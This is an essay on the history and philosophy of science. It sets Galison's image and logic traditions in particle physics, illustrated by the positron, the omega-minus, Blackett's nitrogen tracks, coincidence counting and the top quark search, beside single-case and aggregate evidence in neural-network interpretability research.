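# Image and logic traditions in particle physics and in interpretability research

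## Pictures and counts: Galison's distinction and the terms of the comparison

The image tradition and the logic tradition are two lines of detector-building in twentieth-century particle physics. The historian of science Peter Galison introduced the names in his book *Image and Logic* (1997). Physicists in the image tradition built instruments that made pictures of single events, such as one collision or one decay, and they sometimes announced a new particle from a single photograph. Physicists in the logic tradition built electronic counters, which recorded very little about any one event, so the physicists relied on large numbers of events.

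Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, and they face a similar choice of evidence. They can trace in detail how a network produced one answer, or measure something much simpler over thousands of inputs. Galison did not write about neural networks, so applying his distinction to them is an analogy that needs testing against cases from both fields.

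### How the detectors work

Nobody can see a proton or an electron directly, so physicists detect them by their effects on matter. A fast charged particle knocks electrons off the atoms it passes and leaves a trail of ions, which are atoms with an electric charge. (Particles without charge leave no trail, so physicists infer them from the charged particles they strike or turn into.) Detectors in the image tradition turn this trail into a visible line, and those in the logic tradition usually turn it into an electrical pulse.

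The cloud chamber is the oldest of the picture-making instruments. The Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson developed it to study the atmosphere, and according to CERN's *Charles Thomson Rees Wilson sees particle tracks*, he showed his first rough photographs of tracks at the Royal Society in April 1911. The chamber holds a supersaturated vapour, which is ready to condense but has nothing to condense on. Early chambers reached this state by dropping a piston, which made the gas expand and cool, as the physicist James Trefil explains in Harvard Magazine's *A Discipline Dissected*. Droplets form on ions in the vapour, and a camera photographs the line of droplets. The small demonstration chamber in the University of Oxford's *Cloud chamber* has no piston and instead uses dry ice at the bottom to cool propanol vapour as it sinks from the top.

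A nuclear emulsion is a thick layer of the light-sensitive coating used on photographic film. A charged particle alters the silver grains it crosses, much as light would, and after development a row of dark grains marks its path. The emulsion is both the detector and the record, so there is no camera, and physicists read the tracks under a microscope.

In the bubble chamber, which Donald Glaser invented in 1952, the trail forms in a liquid. CERN describes a chamber filled with a mixture of neon and hydrogen, kept at a pressure of about 5 atmospheres. Just before a beam of particles arrives from the accelerator, the operators lower the pressure to about 2 atmospheres. This leaves the liquid superheated, meaning hot enough to boil but not yet boiling. It boils first along the paths of the charged particles. After a few thousandths of a second the bubbles are about a millimetre across, and a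 flash photograph records them. The liquid also serves as the target. When a beam particle strikes a nucleus, the photograph shows the incoming track, the point of the collision and the tracks of the charged particles that come out of it. A magnet around the chamber bends the paths of charged particles. The direction of the curve gives the sign of the charge, and its tightness gives the momentum.

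The instruments of the logic tradition descend from the Geiger-Müller counter of 1928, a gas-filled tube with a thin wire down the middle and a high voltage between the wire and the wall. A particle that crosses the tube frees a few electrons from the gas. The voltage pulls them towards the wire so strongly that they free more electrons, which free others in turn, until the avalanche is large enough to register as a pulse, heard as a click. The pulse is about the same size whatever set it off, so a physicist learns little from it except that something crossed the tube at a certain moment.

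A spark chamber is a stack of parallel metal plates in a gas such as neon. When counters outside the stack register a particle, a circuit puts a high voltage on alternate plates, and sparks jump across the gaps where the particle has left ions. In his Nobel lecture, the French physicist Georges Charpak dates the device to 1959, credits it to Fukui and Miyamoto, and says the bubble chamber was still "peerless" in the quality of its information.

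In 1968, Charpak invented the multiwire proportional chamber, a faster detector than the spark chamber. It is a box of gas with many parallel wires, each with its own amplifier. The amplifiers can pick up signals much weaker than a spark bright enough to photograph (CERN, *Georges Charpak revolutionizes detection*). The avalanche of electrons set off by a particle reaches one wire, and the neighbouring wires show pulses of the opposite polarity, which makes the wire nearest to the particle easy to identify. Charpak recalls in CERN's *An electronic revolution* that a million pulses a second were easily achievable, 1,000 times the rate of a spark chamber. A computer received the pulses, so nobody had to look at a photograph.

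### Two standards of proof

Galison argues that these differences in hardware went together with different ideas of what proves a claim. A picture gives rich detail about a few events, while a counter gives little detail about very many. The ideal of the image tradition was the golden event, which Galison defines as "the single picture of such clarity and distinctness that it commands acceptance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, 1998). A golden event is so complete, and so free of distortion and background, that the physicist needs no further data. Background here means the ordinary processes that can produce the same record as the effect under study. Many results of the image tradition rested on thousands of pictures, but its members could still go back and examine each one.

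The logic tradition had no equivalent of this. In *Abbild und Logik*, a German translation of the pages in which the book sets out its argument, Galison illustrates the point with cosmic-ray experiments of the 1930s. Experimenters placed one Geiger-Müller counter above a bar of gold and another below it to find out how often charged particles pass through the metal. When both counters fired together, one particle may have crossed the gold, or two unrelated particles may have hit the counters at the same moment. The experimenters could not tell which had happened by inspecting a single coincidence, but they could calculate how many accidental coincidences to expect and look for an excess. For this reason Galison holds, in another passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that arguments in the logic tradition "were inherently and inalienably statistical". The tradition takes its name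 from the sorting circuits, which combined signals by the logical relations "and", "or" and "not".

Image physicists thought that counters missed the details of a process, and that logic physicists could fool themselves as a result. They also distrusted deciding in advance which events to record, since this might discard the ones that mattered. Photographic plates recorded events without such selection, but logic physicists saw this passivity as a weakness, because an experimenter who could not change the apparatus during the run and try again had no good way to rule out error. They were also wary of small numbers of events, and one of them remarked, about a single picture he had taken himself, that anything can happen once.

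Galison restates the quarrel with a distinction from the philosopher Hartry Field between two kinds of reliability. An observer may be reliable because he knows there is a rock whenever one is in front of him, which means he has no misses. He may also be reliable because there is a rock whenever he believes there is one, which means he has no false alarms. The image tradition worried more about misses, and the bubble chamber served it well because the film recorded every charged track that crossed the liquid. The logic tradition worried more about false alarms, so it gave up some of that coverage and used selection and manipulation to avoid them.

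The two kinds of evidence could nevertheless lead to the same particle, and Galison's explanation of why matters for any use of his distinction elsewhere. Physicists assumed that full information about one event is equivalent to partial information about many events of the same class. The assumption is safe for particles because particles of one kind are identical. A physicist can therefore learn what any lambda particle (a short-lived relative of the proton) is like by seeing one in full or by combining fragments of a million.

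### Why the instruments form two families

In his outline of the book for the review symposium *What can particle physicists count on?*, Galison (1999) gives training, technique and mode of demonstration as his grounds for grouping the instruments as he does.

Training passed from teacher to student within each family. Robert Millikan, the American physicist who measured the charge of the electron, learned the cloud-chamber technique by studying Wilson's work. He taught it to Carl Anderson, Anderson taught Glaser, and many of Glaser's students joined the large bubble-chamber teams of the 1960s. Techniques also stayed within each family. Someone who could photograph and measure tracks in a cloud chamber could do the same with an emulsion or a bubble chamber, but had little use for that skill when wiring high-voltage circuits. The families also differed in how they demonstrated a result, with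 the image tradition relying on golden events and the logic tradition on statistical excesses.

Some quantitative evidence supports the grouping. Galison draws on a 1977 dissertation by Edward Barboni, who classified several thousand papers on the weak interaction, the force behind radioactive beta decay, by the type of detector used. In 3,480 pairs of successive publications by the same physicist, the second paper was based on the same type of detector as the first about 94% of the time. The data cover only one branch of particle physics. They show that few physicists moved between the two groups, which does not by itself mean the groups had different ideas of proof.

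Galison places the spark chamber in the logic tradition because of its descent, although it produced visible tracks that physicists photographed. It grew out of counters and was triggered by them, and between 1957 and 1962 *Physics Abstracts* listed papers on it under "counters". "Image" and "logic" therefore refer to historical lineages as well as kinds of data, and an instrument's lineage does not always match the kind of data it produces.

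Galison uses the idea of a trading zone to explain how groups with such different habits could do physics together. In a trading zone, two groups coordinate their work locally although they disagree about what the things they exchange mean. He bases the term on anthropologists' studies of trade between cultures. *Trading Zone* gives the example of theorists who exchange predictions for experimenters' results, and it compares the working language that develops in trading zones to a pidgin, a simplified language that traders develop when they have none in common.

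### How far the distinction reaches

Galison was cautious about how widely his analysis applies. He calls the book "mesoscopic" history, meaning that its scale falls between treating the cloud chamber as representative of all instruments at all times and treating it as one object among many in a particular laboratory. His 1999 outline suggests that aspects of the analysis also apply to optical and radio astronomy, and the book describes a similar dispute over the Space Telescope between astronomers who worked with photographic emulsion and those who preferred electronic detectors. He also mentions medical scanning, but leaves the detailed study of these fields to others. People in all these fields record physical signals from physical objects, which makes their work closer to particle physics than research on neural networks is.

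Historians and philosophers have also disputed the distinction within physics. The two traditions merged in the electronic detectors of the 1970s and 1980s. The philosopher Kent Staley has argued that both had always relied on the same statistical form of argument. The historian Jeff Hughes, another contributor to *What can particle physicists count on?*, considers the division "radically overdrawn" for the years before the Second World War. As early as 1932, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini used counters to control a cloud chamber, and Hughes complains that Galison's book gives this hybrid only one short paragraph.

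Hughes also objects to how researchers select which events to examine and show. In 1924 Blackett used cloud-chamber photographs to demonstrate that alpha particles (helium nuclei from a radioactive source) can break up nitrogen nuclei. According to Hughes, only eight tracks out of 400,000 could be read as evidence of a break-up. That is not a fault in itself, since the process may really be that rare, but someone who sees only the published photograph cannot tell how many others were taken or how the experimenter decided which ones counted. A golden event seems sufficient on its own partly because viewers cannot see this selection.

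### What interpretability researchers study

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure, rather than a developer, adjusts these values gradually until the network does well on many examples. A language model is a network that takes in text and produces more text. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. A vision network takes in an image and produces an output such as the label "dog".

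Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. They are different for each input. Anyone who has a copy of the network can read them all, but it is hard to say what they mean. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an odd kind of natural science whose objects are artificial and abstract, and in which researchers know every part of the network but still do not understand the whole.

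The usual unit of explanation is the feature, a single neuron or a direction in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. Its activations on one prompt are then a list of 1,000 numbers, a₁ to a₁₀₀₀. In the simplest case, a feature is a second list of the same length, v₁ to v₁₀₀₀, and its strength on that prompt is the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀v₁₀₀₀. If the sum is large when the text is in French and small otherwise, a researcher may call this the "French" feature. A single neuron is the special case in which one v is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers use directions as well as single neurons because a network may spread one property over many neurons.

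An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. A researcher might subtract the "French" feature from the activations and check whether the model stops answering in French. Such tests matter because a property may be readable from the activations even if the network does not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this as one of several gaps between an observation and a claim about mechanism. Another is that a successful intervention may show that a component affects the behaviour without showing what the component does. On their account, the field's goal is to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations.

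### The proposed mapping

Four kinds of evidence about neural networks are candidates for the comparison. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output while a model processed one prompt. A feature visualization is an image optimized to strongly activate a chosen part of a vision network. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, and its accuracy is the share of examples it gets right. Dataset-wide metrics score a proposed explanation over a large collection of inputs. The table sets these four beside Galison's traditions, an analogy that Galison did not propose.

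| | Single-case evidence | Aggregate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Image tradition: a photograph of one event | Logic tradition: a count of many events |
| Interpretability | Attribution graph of one prompt; feature visualization | Probe accuracy; dataset-wide metrics |
| Strength | Much detail about one case | Coverage of many cases |
| Usual complaint | The case may be a fluke, or a product of selection | The number may hide how the process works |

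Feature visualization fits the comparison least well. A bubble-chamber photograph records something that happened, whereas a feature visualization is an artificial input that no user gave the network. It belongs in the left-hand column because it offers one striking picture as evidence about one part of the network. An attribution graph does concern a real run of the model, but it is not a passive record either, because it depends on the features the researcher has chosen and on the method that assigns influence to them. People who draw attribution graphs therefore cannot use the image physicists' favourite defence, that the film simply recorded whatever passed through.

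The table also compares kinds of evidence, not communities. Galison's traditions each had their own teachers, skills and careers, but in interpretability one researcher can draw an attribution graph and train a probe on the same model.

Observations are much easier to repeat with a neural network than with particle collisions. A physicist could not make the same collision happen again, so the remark that anything can happen once was a serious objection. An interpretability researcher can rerun the same prompt and get the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, and can intervene at any point in the network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. A fluke of the apparatus is therefore less of a worry than it was in a cloud chamber.

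The physicists had an advantage that interpretability researchers lack, because all lambda particles are identical. Prompts differ, and a model that solves one addition problem in one way may solve the next in another. A complete account of how a model processes a single prompt can establish that a mechanism exists in the network, but not its prevalence, meaning the share of a stated population of cases in which it occurs. Measuring prevalence requires looking at more cases.

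## One photograph as proof: the positron in 1932 and the omega-minus in 1964

Carl Anderson's photograph of a positron and Brookhaven National Laboratory's photograph of an omega-minus are two of the most famous golden events. In both cases, the argument also drew on established laws of physics and what physicists knew from other photographs. Anderson found the positron without looking for a new particle, while the Brookhaven team was searching for one whose mass theorists had already predicted.

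### Anderson's lead plate

Anderson was a young physicist at Caltech when Robert Millikan asked him to measure the energies of the electrons in cosmic radiation. He built a cloud chamber inside a powerful magnet. Electrons have a negative charge, so the magnet should have bent all their tracks the same way. But about half the particles seemed to be positive, as Anderson recalls in *Unraveling the Particle Content of Cosmic Rays*.

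Most of the slow positive particles ionized the gas too weakly to be protons, the obvious candidates. Anderson suspected they were ordinary electrons travelling upwards, because an electron going up curves the same way as a positive particle going down. Millikan replied that cosmic rays come down, so the particles had to be protons. They could not settle the argument from the photographs, because a plain track does not show which end the particle entered from.

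A lead plate across the middle of the chamber showed which way a particle was moving. A particle loses energy in the lead, and the magnet then bends it more tightly, so it must have come out on the side where the track is more curved. Anderson remembered inserting the plate to settle the dispute with Millikan. Leone and Robotti (2012), in *An uninvited guest*, doubt this, because in June 1932 he planned to use lead to study how cosmic rays scatter and expected to settle the direction question by measuring ionization.

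He took the decisive photograph on 2 August 1932. Anderson's *The Positive Electron*, published the following March, gives the measurements. The magnetic field was 15,000 gauss and the plate was 6 millimetres thick. His figures correspond to a circle about 14 centimetres in radius below the plate and about 5 centimetres above it. For a particle with the same amount of charge as an electron, the momentum p follows from the field H and the radius ρ:

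pc = 300 × H × ρ

Here c is the speed of light, H is in gauss, ρ is in centimetres, and the result is in electronvolts (one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). This gives a pc of 63 million electronvolts (MeV) below the plate and about 23 MeV above it. For a particle as light as an electron, pc is almost the same as the energy, so the particle had about these energies as it entered the plate from below and left through the top. Given the direction of the field, a particle moving upwards and curving this way had to be positively charged.

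A proton is also positive, but it could not have made this track. A proton's mass, expressed as energy, is 938 MeV, about 1,836 times an electron's. At the momentum measured above the plate, a particle that heavy would have moved slowly, with a kinetic energy (p²/2m) of about 0.3 MeV, and would have stopped after about 5 millimetres of air. The visible track was more than 5 centimetres long, with no noticeable change in curvature.

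An electron moving downwards would fit the direction of the curve, but it would have had to enter the lead with about 20 MeV and leave with about 60, which Anderson dismissed as "completely untenable". Anyone who knows how lead slows particles can rule out both the proton and the downward electron from this one photograph.

Anderson needed his other photographs for a statistical argument against a third possibility, that two unrelated electrons had made the two halves of the track. The lines were so sharp that the electrons would have had to cross the chamber within about a fiftieth of a second of each other. Sharp tracks with this much curvature appeared only about once in 500 exposures, and the two would also have had to line up at the plate.

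Anderson considered another explanation, in which a photon (a particle of light, which leaves no track) struck the lead from above and knocked out two particles, one upwards and one downwards. The photograph does not rule this out, but the particle in the upper half would still have been light and positive, so the main conclusion held either way.

The picture was less informative about the exact charge and mass. Anderson had not measured the ionization along this track, so he estimated the charge from the energy lost in the lead, which he put at about 38 MeV. Even allowing for experimental error, the rate of loss was less than four times that of an electron. Since the rate rises with the square of the charge, the charge was less than twice an electron's. For the mass he gave only an upper limit of about twenty electron masses, because a heavier particle with the same two curvatures would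 have lost less energy than the ionization implied. This limit is far below the mass of a proton, but it does not show that the new particle has the same mass as an electron.

Anderson published better evidence on the charge later in 1933, in *Cosmic-Ray Positive and Negative Electrons*. He counted the droplets per centimetre along many tracks, measured energy losses in lead, and found that positive and negative particles ionized the gas by about the same amount.

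By the time of the March paper, Anderson had 1,300 photographs, which included 15 tracks of positive particles that had crossed the lead and were too light to be protons. These 15 tracks do not show what share of cosmic rays were positrons, because he had six or seven hundred positive tracks in all, and many were too short or too energetic for him to identify the particle.

### The same particle without the plate

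Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie photographed positrons in Paris by April 1932, some months before Anderson, but did not recognize them. Leone and Robotti describe how the pair, while studying radiation from a polonium-beryllium source, saw cloud chamber tracks that looked like electron tracks but curved the wrong way. Joliot and Curie concluded that these were electrons moving back towards the source. They wrote to Niels Bohr, who suggested that electrons might have scattered in the chamber walls. They had no plate inside the chamber to show the direction of travel, so backward-moving electrons remained a reasonable explanation.

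Other physicists were at first sceptical of Anderson's photograph, which he reported briefly in September 1932, according to the biographical entry *Anderson, Carl David*. In Cambridge, Blackett and Occhialini then took some 700 photographs with their counter-controlled cloud chamber. By February 1933 they had found 14 tracks they thought were almost certainly made by positrons, many of them in showers of particles spreading from one point. The common starting point showed which way the particles had travelled, so no lead plate was needed to establish their direction. Leone and Robotti credit this larger collection with removing the remaining doubt.

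The British theorist Paul Dirac had described a positive counterpart of the electron in 1931. Anderson says he knew of Dirac's theory but that it played no part in the discovery. Blackett and Occhialini later connected the discovery to the theory.

### The missing tenth particle

By the early 1960s physicists had found many short-lived particles. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had independently proposed a way to sort them into families, known as unitary symmetry or the eightfold way. The scheme uses a property called strangeness, a whole number whose total stays the same when particles interact through the strong force, which holds nuclei together. The weak force can change this total, normally by one at a time.

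One family had places for ten particles, and nine of the places matched known particles. Barnes, Connolly and colleagues (1964), in *Observation of a Hyperon with Strangeness Minus Three*, set out the pattern:

| Strangeness | Particles in the family | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,238 |
| −1 | 3 | 1,385 |
| −2 | 2 | 1,532 |
| −3 | 1, not yet found | about 1,680 (predicted) |

The mass rises by 147 MeV at each step, so the next value should be 1,532 + 147 = 1,679 MeV. The scheme also required the missing particle, the omega-minus, to have a negative charge and no positive or neutral partners.

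The predicted mass also meant that the omega-minus should leave a visible track, as Samios (1994) explains in *Baryon Spectroscopy and the Omega Minus*. The other members of the family decay through the strong force, far too quickly to leave one. To decay that way, the omega-minus would have to turn into a xi particle and a kaon, which together have a mass of about 1,815 MeV. An omega-minus of 1,680 MeV is too light for that. It could decay only through the much slower weak force, so it should travel a few centimetres through a bubble chamber first.

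Nicholas Samios and his colleagues at Brookhaven fired negative kaons, which have strangeness −1, into an 80-inch chamber of liquid hydrogen. They took about 100,000 pictures, each with five to ten kaons crossing the liquid. Analysts examined the pictures by eye, and a physicist was always on shift to judge anything unusual. Samios was on shift when the omega-minus event turned up.

He noticed that a lambda particle had decayed in the picture, but its path did not lead back to the point where a negative track had suddenly changed direction. The particle leaving that point also had more momentum than it could have gained from the decay of a negative xi, the most likely familiar explanation. He marked the event for measurement the next morning. While several physicists were discussing it, one noticed an electron-positron pair, the sign of a photon. Someone joked that there might be a second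 pair, and within a minute they found one. Seeing both pairs was very lucky, because a photon typically crosses about ten metres of liquid hydrogen before it produces a pair, and the chamber was about two metres long.

The team read the event as this chain:

- A negative kaon hit a proton and produced an omega-minus, a positive kaon and a neutral kaon.
- The omega-minus decayed into a neutral xi and a negative pion.
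- The neutral xi decayed into a lambda and a neutral pion.
- The lambda decayed into a proton and a negative pion, and the neutral pion into two photons.

The team worked backwards from the visible tracks to the neutral particles. If a particle's decay products have total energy E and total momentum p, its mass M satisfies M² = E² − p², in units where the speed of light is 1. They reconstructed the lambda and the neutral pion first, combined them to get the xi, and added the negative pion to get the omega-minus. They found the neutral kaon from the energy and momentum missing at the original collision.

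| Particle | Calculated from | Mass in this event (MeV) | Accepted mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Proton and negative pion | 1,116 ± 2 | 1,116 |
| Neutral pion | Two photons | 135.1 ± 1.5 | 135 |
| Neutral xi | Lambda and neutral pion | 1,316 ± 4 | 1,315 |
| Neutral kaon | Missing energy and momentum | 500 ± 25 | 498 |
| Omega-minus | Neutral xi and negative pion | 1,686 ± 12 | None in 1964 |

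Physicists already knew the masses in the first four rows, so those rows check the reading of the photograph. The team would have been unlikely to get all four right if it had matched the wrong tracks.

Barnes and colleagues also tested whether a known particle could have made the decaying track. The negative particle from the decay had a sideways momentum of 248 ± 5 MeV/c. They listed ten decays of known particles, and only one could produce that much, a rare decay of the negative xi into an electron, a neutron and a neutrino. They rejected it because strangeness would change by two in one step, and because it left the lambda and the two photons unexplained.

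A second event followed within the year, and by February 1968 the group had eight. The measured mass settled at 1,673.3 ± 1.0 MeV, and the current value in the Particle Data Group's *Ω⁻ Mass* is 1,672.45 ± 0.29 MeV. The first measurement was about 14 MeV too high, slightly more than its stated error. One event also could not establish the particle's spin, a kind of built-in rotation, so physicists took the value 3/2 from the family the particle belonged to. Experiments did not rule out a spin of 1/2 until 1978, according to the Particle Data Group's *Ω Baryons*.

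### What a prediction adds to one event

Anyone who looks through 100,000 photographs will find some odd ones, and can often think of a new particle to explain an odd event after seeing it. A prediction made in advance removes most of that freedom, so the Brookhaven team could not choose the particle's charge, strangeness or mass to suit the picture.

The measured mass was 6 MeV from the prediction. If a misread event were equally likely to give any mass within a range of 1,000 MeV, it would come that close only about once in 80 times. The event also had to show the right charge and strangeness, and a lifetime long enough to leave a track.

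The prediction also influenced the search, which weakens this argument somewhat. The team had analysed only part of the film and was looking for the decays expected from an omega-minus. But Samios picked out the event because of the stray lambda and the high momentum, before anyone had calculated the mass. Although the high momentum already suggested a heavy parent particle, it did not guarantee a mass near 1,680 MeV.

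Anyone could have predicted the mass by adding another 147 MeV, but the combination of strangeness −3 and a long life was harder to guess without the scheme. An article in the Caltech magazine therefore went too far in arguing that the predicted properties were so unusual that nobody could have reached them by extrapolation alone. Barnes and colleagues note in a footnote that an event Y. Eisenberg published in 1954 was possibly an omega-minus, but at that time there was no family of ten with an empty place for it.

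An event that matches a prediction does not always convince physicists. In 1975 Samios and his colleagues found one bubble-chamber event that contained two new particles with charm, a property similar to strangeness. The difference between their masses was 166 ± 15 MeV, close to a theoretical estimate. Later work confirmed the particles, but many physicists doubted the event at first. Samios gives three reasons: physicists had not yet accepted charm, a similar experiment at CERN had found no such events, and results from the Stanford accelerator seemed to count against it. There were rival schemes in 1964 too, but physicists already knew many strange particles and how they behaved, and the omega-minus fitted into a pattern they could check in other ways.

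### Blackett's eight tracks

Hughes's example of selection is Blackett's 1924 work, which followed up Ernest Rutherford's 1919 discovery that alpha particles sometimes knock protons out of nitrogen nuclei. Rutherford could not tell what happened to the alpha particle afterwards. A cloud-chamber photograph should show three tracks leaving the collision if the alpha particle flew away, but only two if the nucleus absorbed it.

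Blackett (1948), in *Cloud chamber researches in nuclear physics and cosmic radiation*, describes how he first studied ordinary collisions, in which the alpha particle bounces off a nucleus. The angles of the resulting fork give the mass of the nucleus, and his results for hydrogen, helium and oxygen were within about 5% of the known values, so he knew what a normal fork looked like. In 1924 he took 23,000 photographs in a few months, averaging 18 tracks each, and checked every track. Eight forks were clearly abnormal, and each had two tracks leaving it. The nitrogen nucleus had absorbed the alpha particle and turned into a heavy form of oxygen.

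Hughes thinks calling this work a golden event is "deeply problematic". He argues that Rutherford and his supporters heavily publicized the eight tracks while ignoring or playing down experiments elsewhere that gave less clear or even contradictory results. He sees the published cloud-chamber photographs of the 1920s and 1930s as part of larger research programmes, not as plain records of nature.

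Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, replies that his claim about the reality of particles is "historical, not transhistorical". He wanted to explain how cloud-chamber tracks became the evidence physicists and philosophers cited in arguments about whether particles are real. The physicist Max Born, for example, said that a cloud chamber gives better evidence of a proton than an eyewitness has of a shooting, because the witness cannot see the bullet's path. Galison calls such instruments "technologies of the real" and says he was studying how methods became standard rather than disputes over particular results. He does not think the results were arbitrary, because the standards of proof were deeply rooted in the instruments and theories of the period.

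This defends the book but leaves open whether Blackett's eight tracks were good evidence, a question his own figures help more to answer. He found eight forks in about 414,000 tracks, or one in roughly 50,000. In a later run with a larger chamber, he found four more in 350,000 tracks in nitrogen, a broadly similar rate. He also photographed 750,000 tracks in argon and found no disintegrations, although at the rate of the first nitrogen run he would have expected about 14. If the abnormal forks had been oddities that appear in any large set of photographs, some should have appeared in argon.

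Anderson and the Brookhaven team also published how many photographs they had taken, so readers knew how rare the chosen event was. Hughes's complaint about the neglected experiments is harder to answer, because Blackett's count covers only his own photographs and not what physicists in other laboratories had found.

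## Counting as proof: coincidence counters and the top quark

In *Das Wesen der Höhenstrahlung* (1929), the physicists Walther Bothe and Werner Kolhörster tried to find out what cosmic rays are, using two Geiger-Müller counters and a block of gold. Most physicists thought cosmic rays were gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation akin to light, because no other known radiation could get through as much matter. Gamma rays have no charge, so a counter registers only the electrons they knock out of atoms, and lead or gold should stop those electrons far more easily than it stops gamma rays. Bothe and Kolhörster therefore measured how well the charged particles registered by their counters could penetrate metal.

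### Two counters and a block of gold

They placed one counter above the other inside a shield of iron and lead, and a moving film recorded the pulses from both. A single pulse was no use because traces of radioactivity in the counters' walls could also trigger them. Even in a salt mine 406 metres underground, surrounded by lead, the lower counter fired five to six times a minute.

Coincidences were more informative. Bothe and Kolhörster counted two pulses as a coincidence if they came within a hundredth of a second of each other. The weak radiation from the walls could not cross both counters, and two stacked counters in the mine did not fire together at all in an hour. In the attic of the Berlin laboratory, they fired together several times a minute.

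Some coincidences happen by accident. If the first counter fires N₁ times a second and the second N₂ times, and pulses count as coincident when they are less than a time τ apart, the accidental rate is:

R = 2τN₁N₂

Each pulse in the first counter opens a window that runs from τ before it to τ after it. The windows together cover a fraction 2τN₁ of the time, and unrelated pulses from the second counter fall into them in that proportion. (The formula assumes that the windows rarely overlap.)

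In the attic the upper counter fired 55.3 times a minute and the lower one 33.9 times, or 0.92 and 0.565 times a second. With τ = 0.01 seconds, R = 2 × 0.01 × 0.92 × 0.565, which is about 0.0104 a second, or 225 in the 360-minute run. Bothe and Kolhörster subtracted these accidental coincidences and had 986 left, so nearly one in five of the original total was accidental. They checked the formula by counting pulses between 0.01 and 0.02 seconds apart, almost all of which should be unrelated, and found the number it predicted.

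Bothe and Kolhörster then put 4.1 centimetres of gold between the counters. In another 360 minutes they counted 743 coincidences beyond the accidental ones, 24.6 ± 4.2% fewer than without the gold. About three quarters of the charged particles had crossed the gold, so the particles were roughly as penetrating as cosmic rays. Bothe and Kolhörster concluded that the charged particles were the cosmic rays and not a by-product of gamma rays.

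*Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) explains that the count did not prove quite that much. Rossi, a young Italian physicist, pointed out that the argument relied on a theory of how gamma rays knock out electrons, which physicists had tested only at around 1 MeV. If cosmic gamma rays had far more energy than the theory implied, their electrons might also get through the gold. The experiment showed that single charged particles could cross 4 centimetres of gold, but not where they came from.

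Rossi also built a better coincidence circuit, with a time resolution ten times finer. Since the accidental rate is proportional to τ, this cut the rate to a tenth. His circuit could also require three or more counters to fire together, which happens by chance much less often. Modern electronics have shortened the window much further. In an example from CERN teaching slides, two counters that each fire 100 times a second, with pulses 50 billionths of a second long, produce one accidental coincidence every 1,000 seconds.

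### From a count to sigma

An excess over the expected background may itself be luck, because counts vary from one run to the next. Suppose the background produces b events on average, each independent of the others. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of seeing at least n events from background alone:

P(at least n) = 1 − e⁻ᵇ × (1 + b + b²/2! + … + bⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!)

For example, if physicists expect 0.56 background events and see 2, the probability that background alone would produce at least that many is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵⁶ × 1.56, or about 11%. That is weak evidence, although the count is more than three times the expectation. With ten times as much data and the same ratio, they would expect 5.6 events and see 20, and the probability would fall to about 2 in a million. The formula also works for a single event, in which case the probability depends only on the expected background, b.

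Physicists usually convert this probability into sigma. They find the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the same share of the area beyond it, and give that point's distance from the centre in standard deviations.

| Sigma | Probability from background alone | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

When b is large, sigma is roughly the excess divided by the square root of b. Bothe and Kolhörster's 986 extra coincidences over an expected 225 come to more than 60 sigma, so chance was never a serious explanation. Particle physicists today conventionally claim a discovery only at five sigma or above, and journals are very reluctant to print the word "discovery" below that level, according to Lyons (2013), *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*.

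The probability in the table is the chance of getting such a large count from background alone, and it is only as good as the estimate of b. It is not the probability that the new particle does not exist.

### The search for the top quark

The top quark is the heaviest of the six known quarks, some of which make up the proton. Physicists expected it to exist once they found its partner, the bottom quark, but no theory predicted its mass. It lasts only about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, so it cannot leave a track as the omega-minus did.

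The name Collider Detector at Fermilab (CDF) refers both to a detector near Chicago and to the collaboration of some 400 physicists who used it. They looked for collisions between protons and antiprotons that had produced a top quark and its antiparticle. Each should decay into a bottom quark and a W boson, a carrier of the weak force. The W boson then decays either into two quarks or into a lepton (here an electron or its heavier relative, the muon) and a neutrino. Quarks show up in the detector as narrow sprays of particles called jets. The neutrino escapes undetected, but physicists can tell that something is missing because the other particles' momenta don't balance.

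Other processes can produce the same combination of leptons and jets, so the physicists chose selection rules that removed most of the background and kept as much of the signal as possible. *Evidence for Top Quark Production in p̄p Collisions at √s=1.8 TeV* (Abe, Albrow and colleagues) describes the rules that CDF used for its 1994 result.

One search selected events with two leptons of opposite charge, at least two jets and a large momentum imbalance. Only about 5% of top pairs decay this way, but few other processes produce similar events. Requiring two jets cut the background to a quarter and, assuming a top quark mass of 160 GeV (a GeV is 1,000 MeV), kept 84% of the signal. Two events met all the criteria.

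The other search covered the 30% of top pairs that give one lepton and several jets. CDF required at least three jets, which left 52 events, most of them probably background. The physicists then looked for a "tag", a sign that a jet came from a bottom quark. A vertex tag is a decay point slightly away from the collision, since a particle containing a bottom quark travels a short way before it decays. A soft-lepton tag is an extra low-momentum lepton, which bottom quarks often produce.

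CDF estimated how many tags to expect from background by measuring how often tags occurred in ordinary jets and applying that rate to the 52 events, because calculated predictions for events with three or more jets were uncertain by about a factor of two. The physicists expected this method to overestimate the background. They tested it on events with only one or two jets, where top quarks should be rare, and found 16 vertex tags against a prediction of 22.1 ± 4.0, and 45 soft-lepton tags against 44 ± 3.4.

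They had good reason to be careful. In 1984 the UA1 collaboration at CERN reported "clear evidence" of a top quark with a mass of 30 to 50 GeV (Grannis, *The Search for the Top Quark*, 2026). But UA1 had underestimated its background, and the excess disappeared. CDF later measured the top quark's mass at about 176 GeV.

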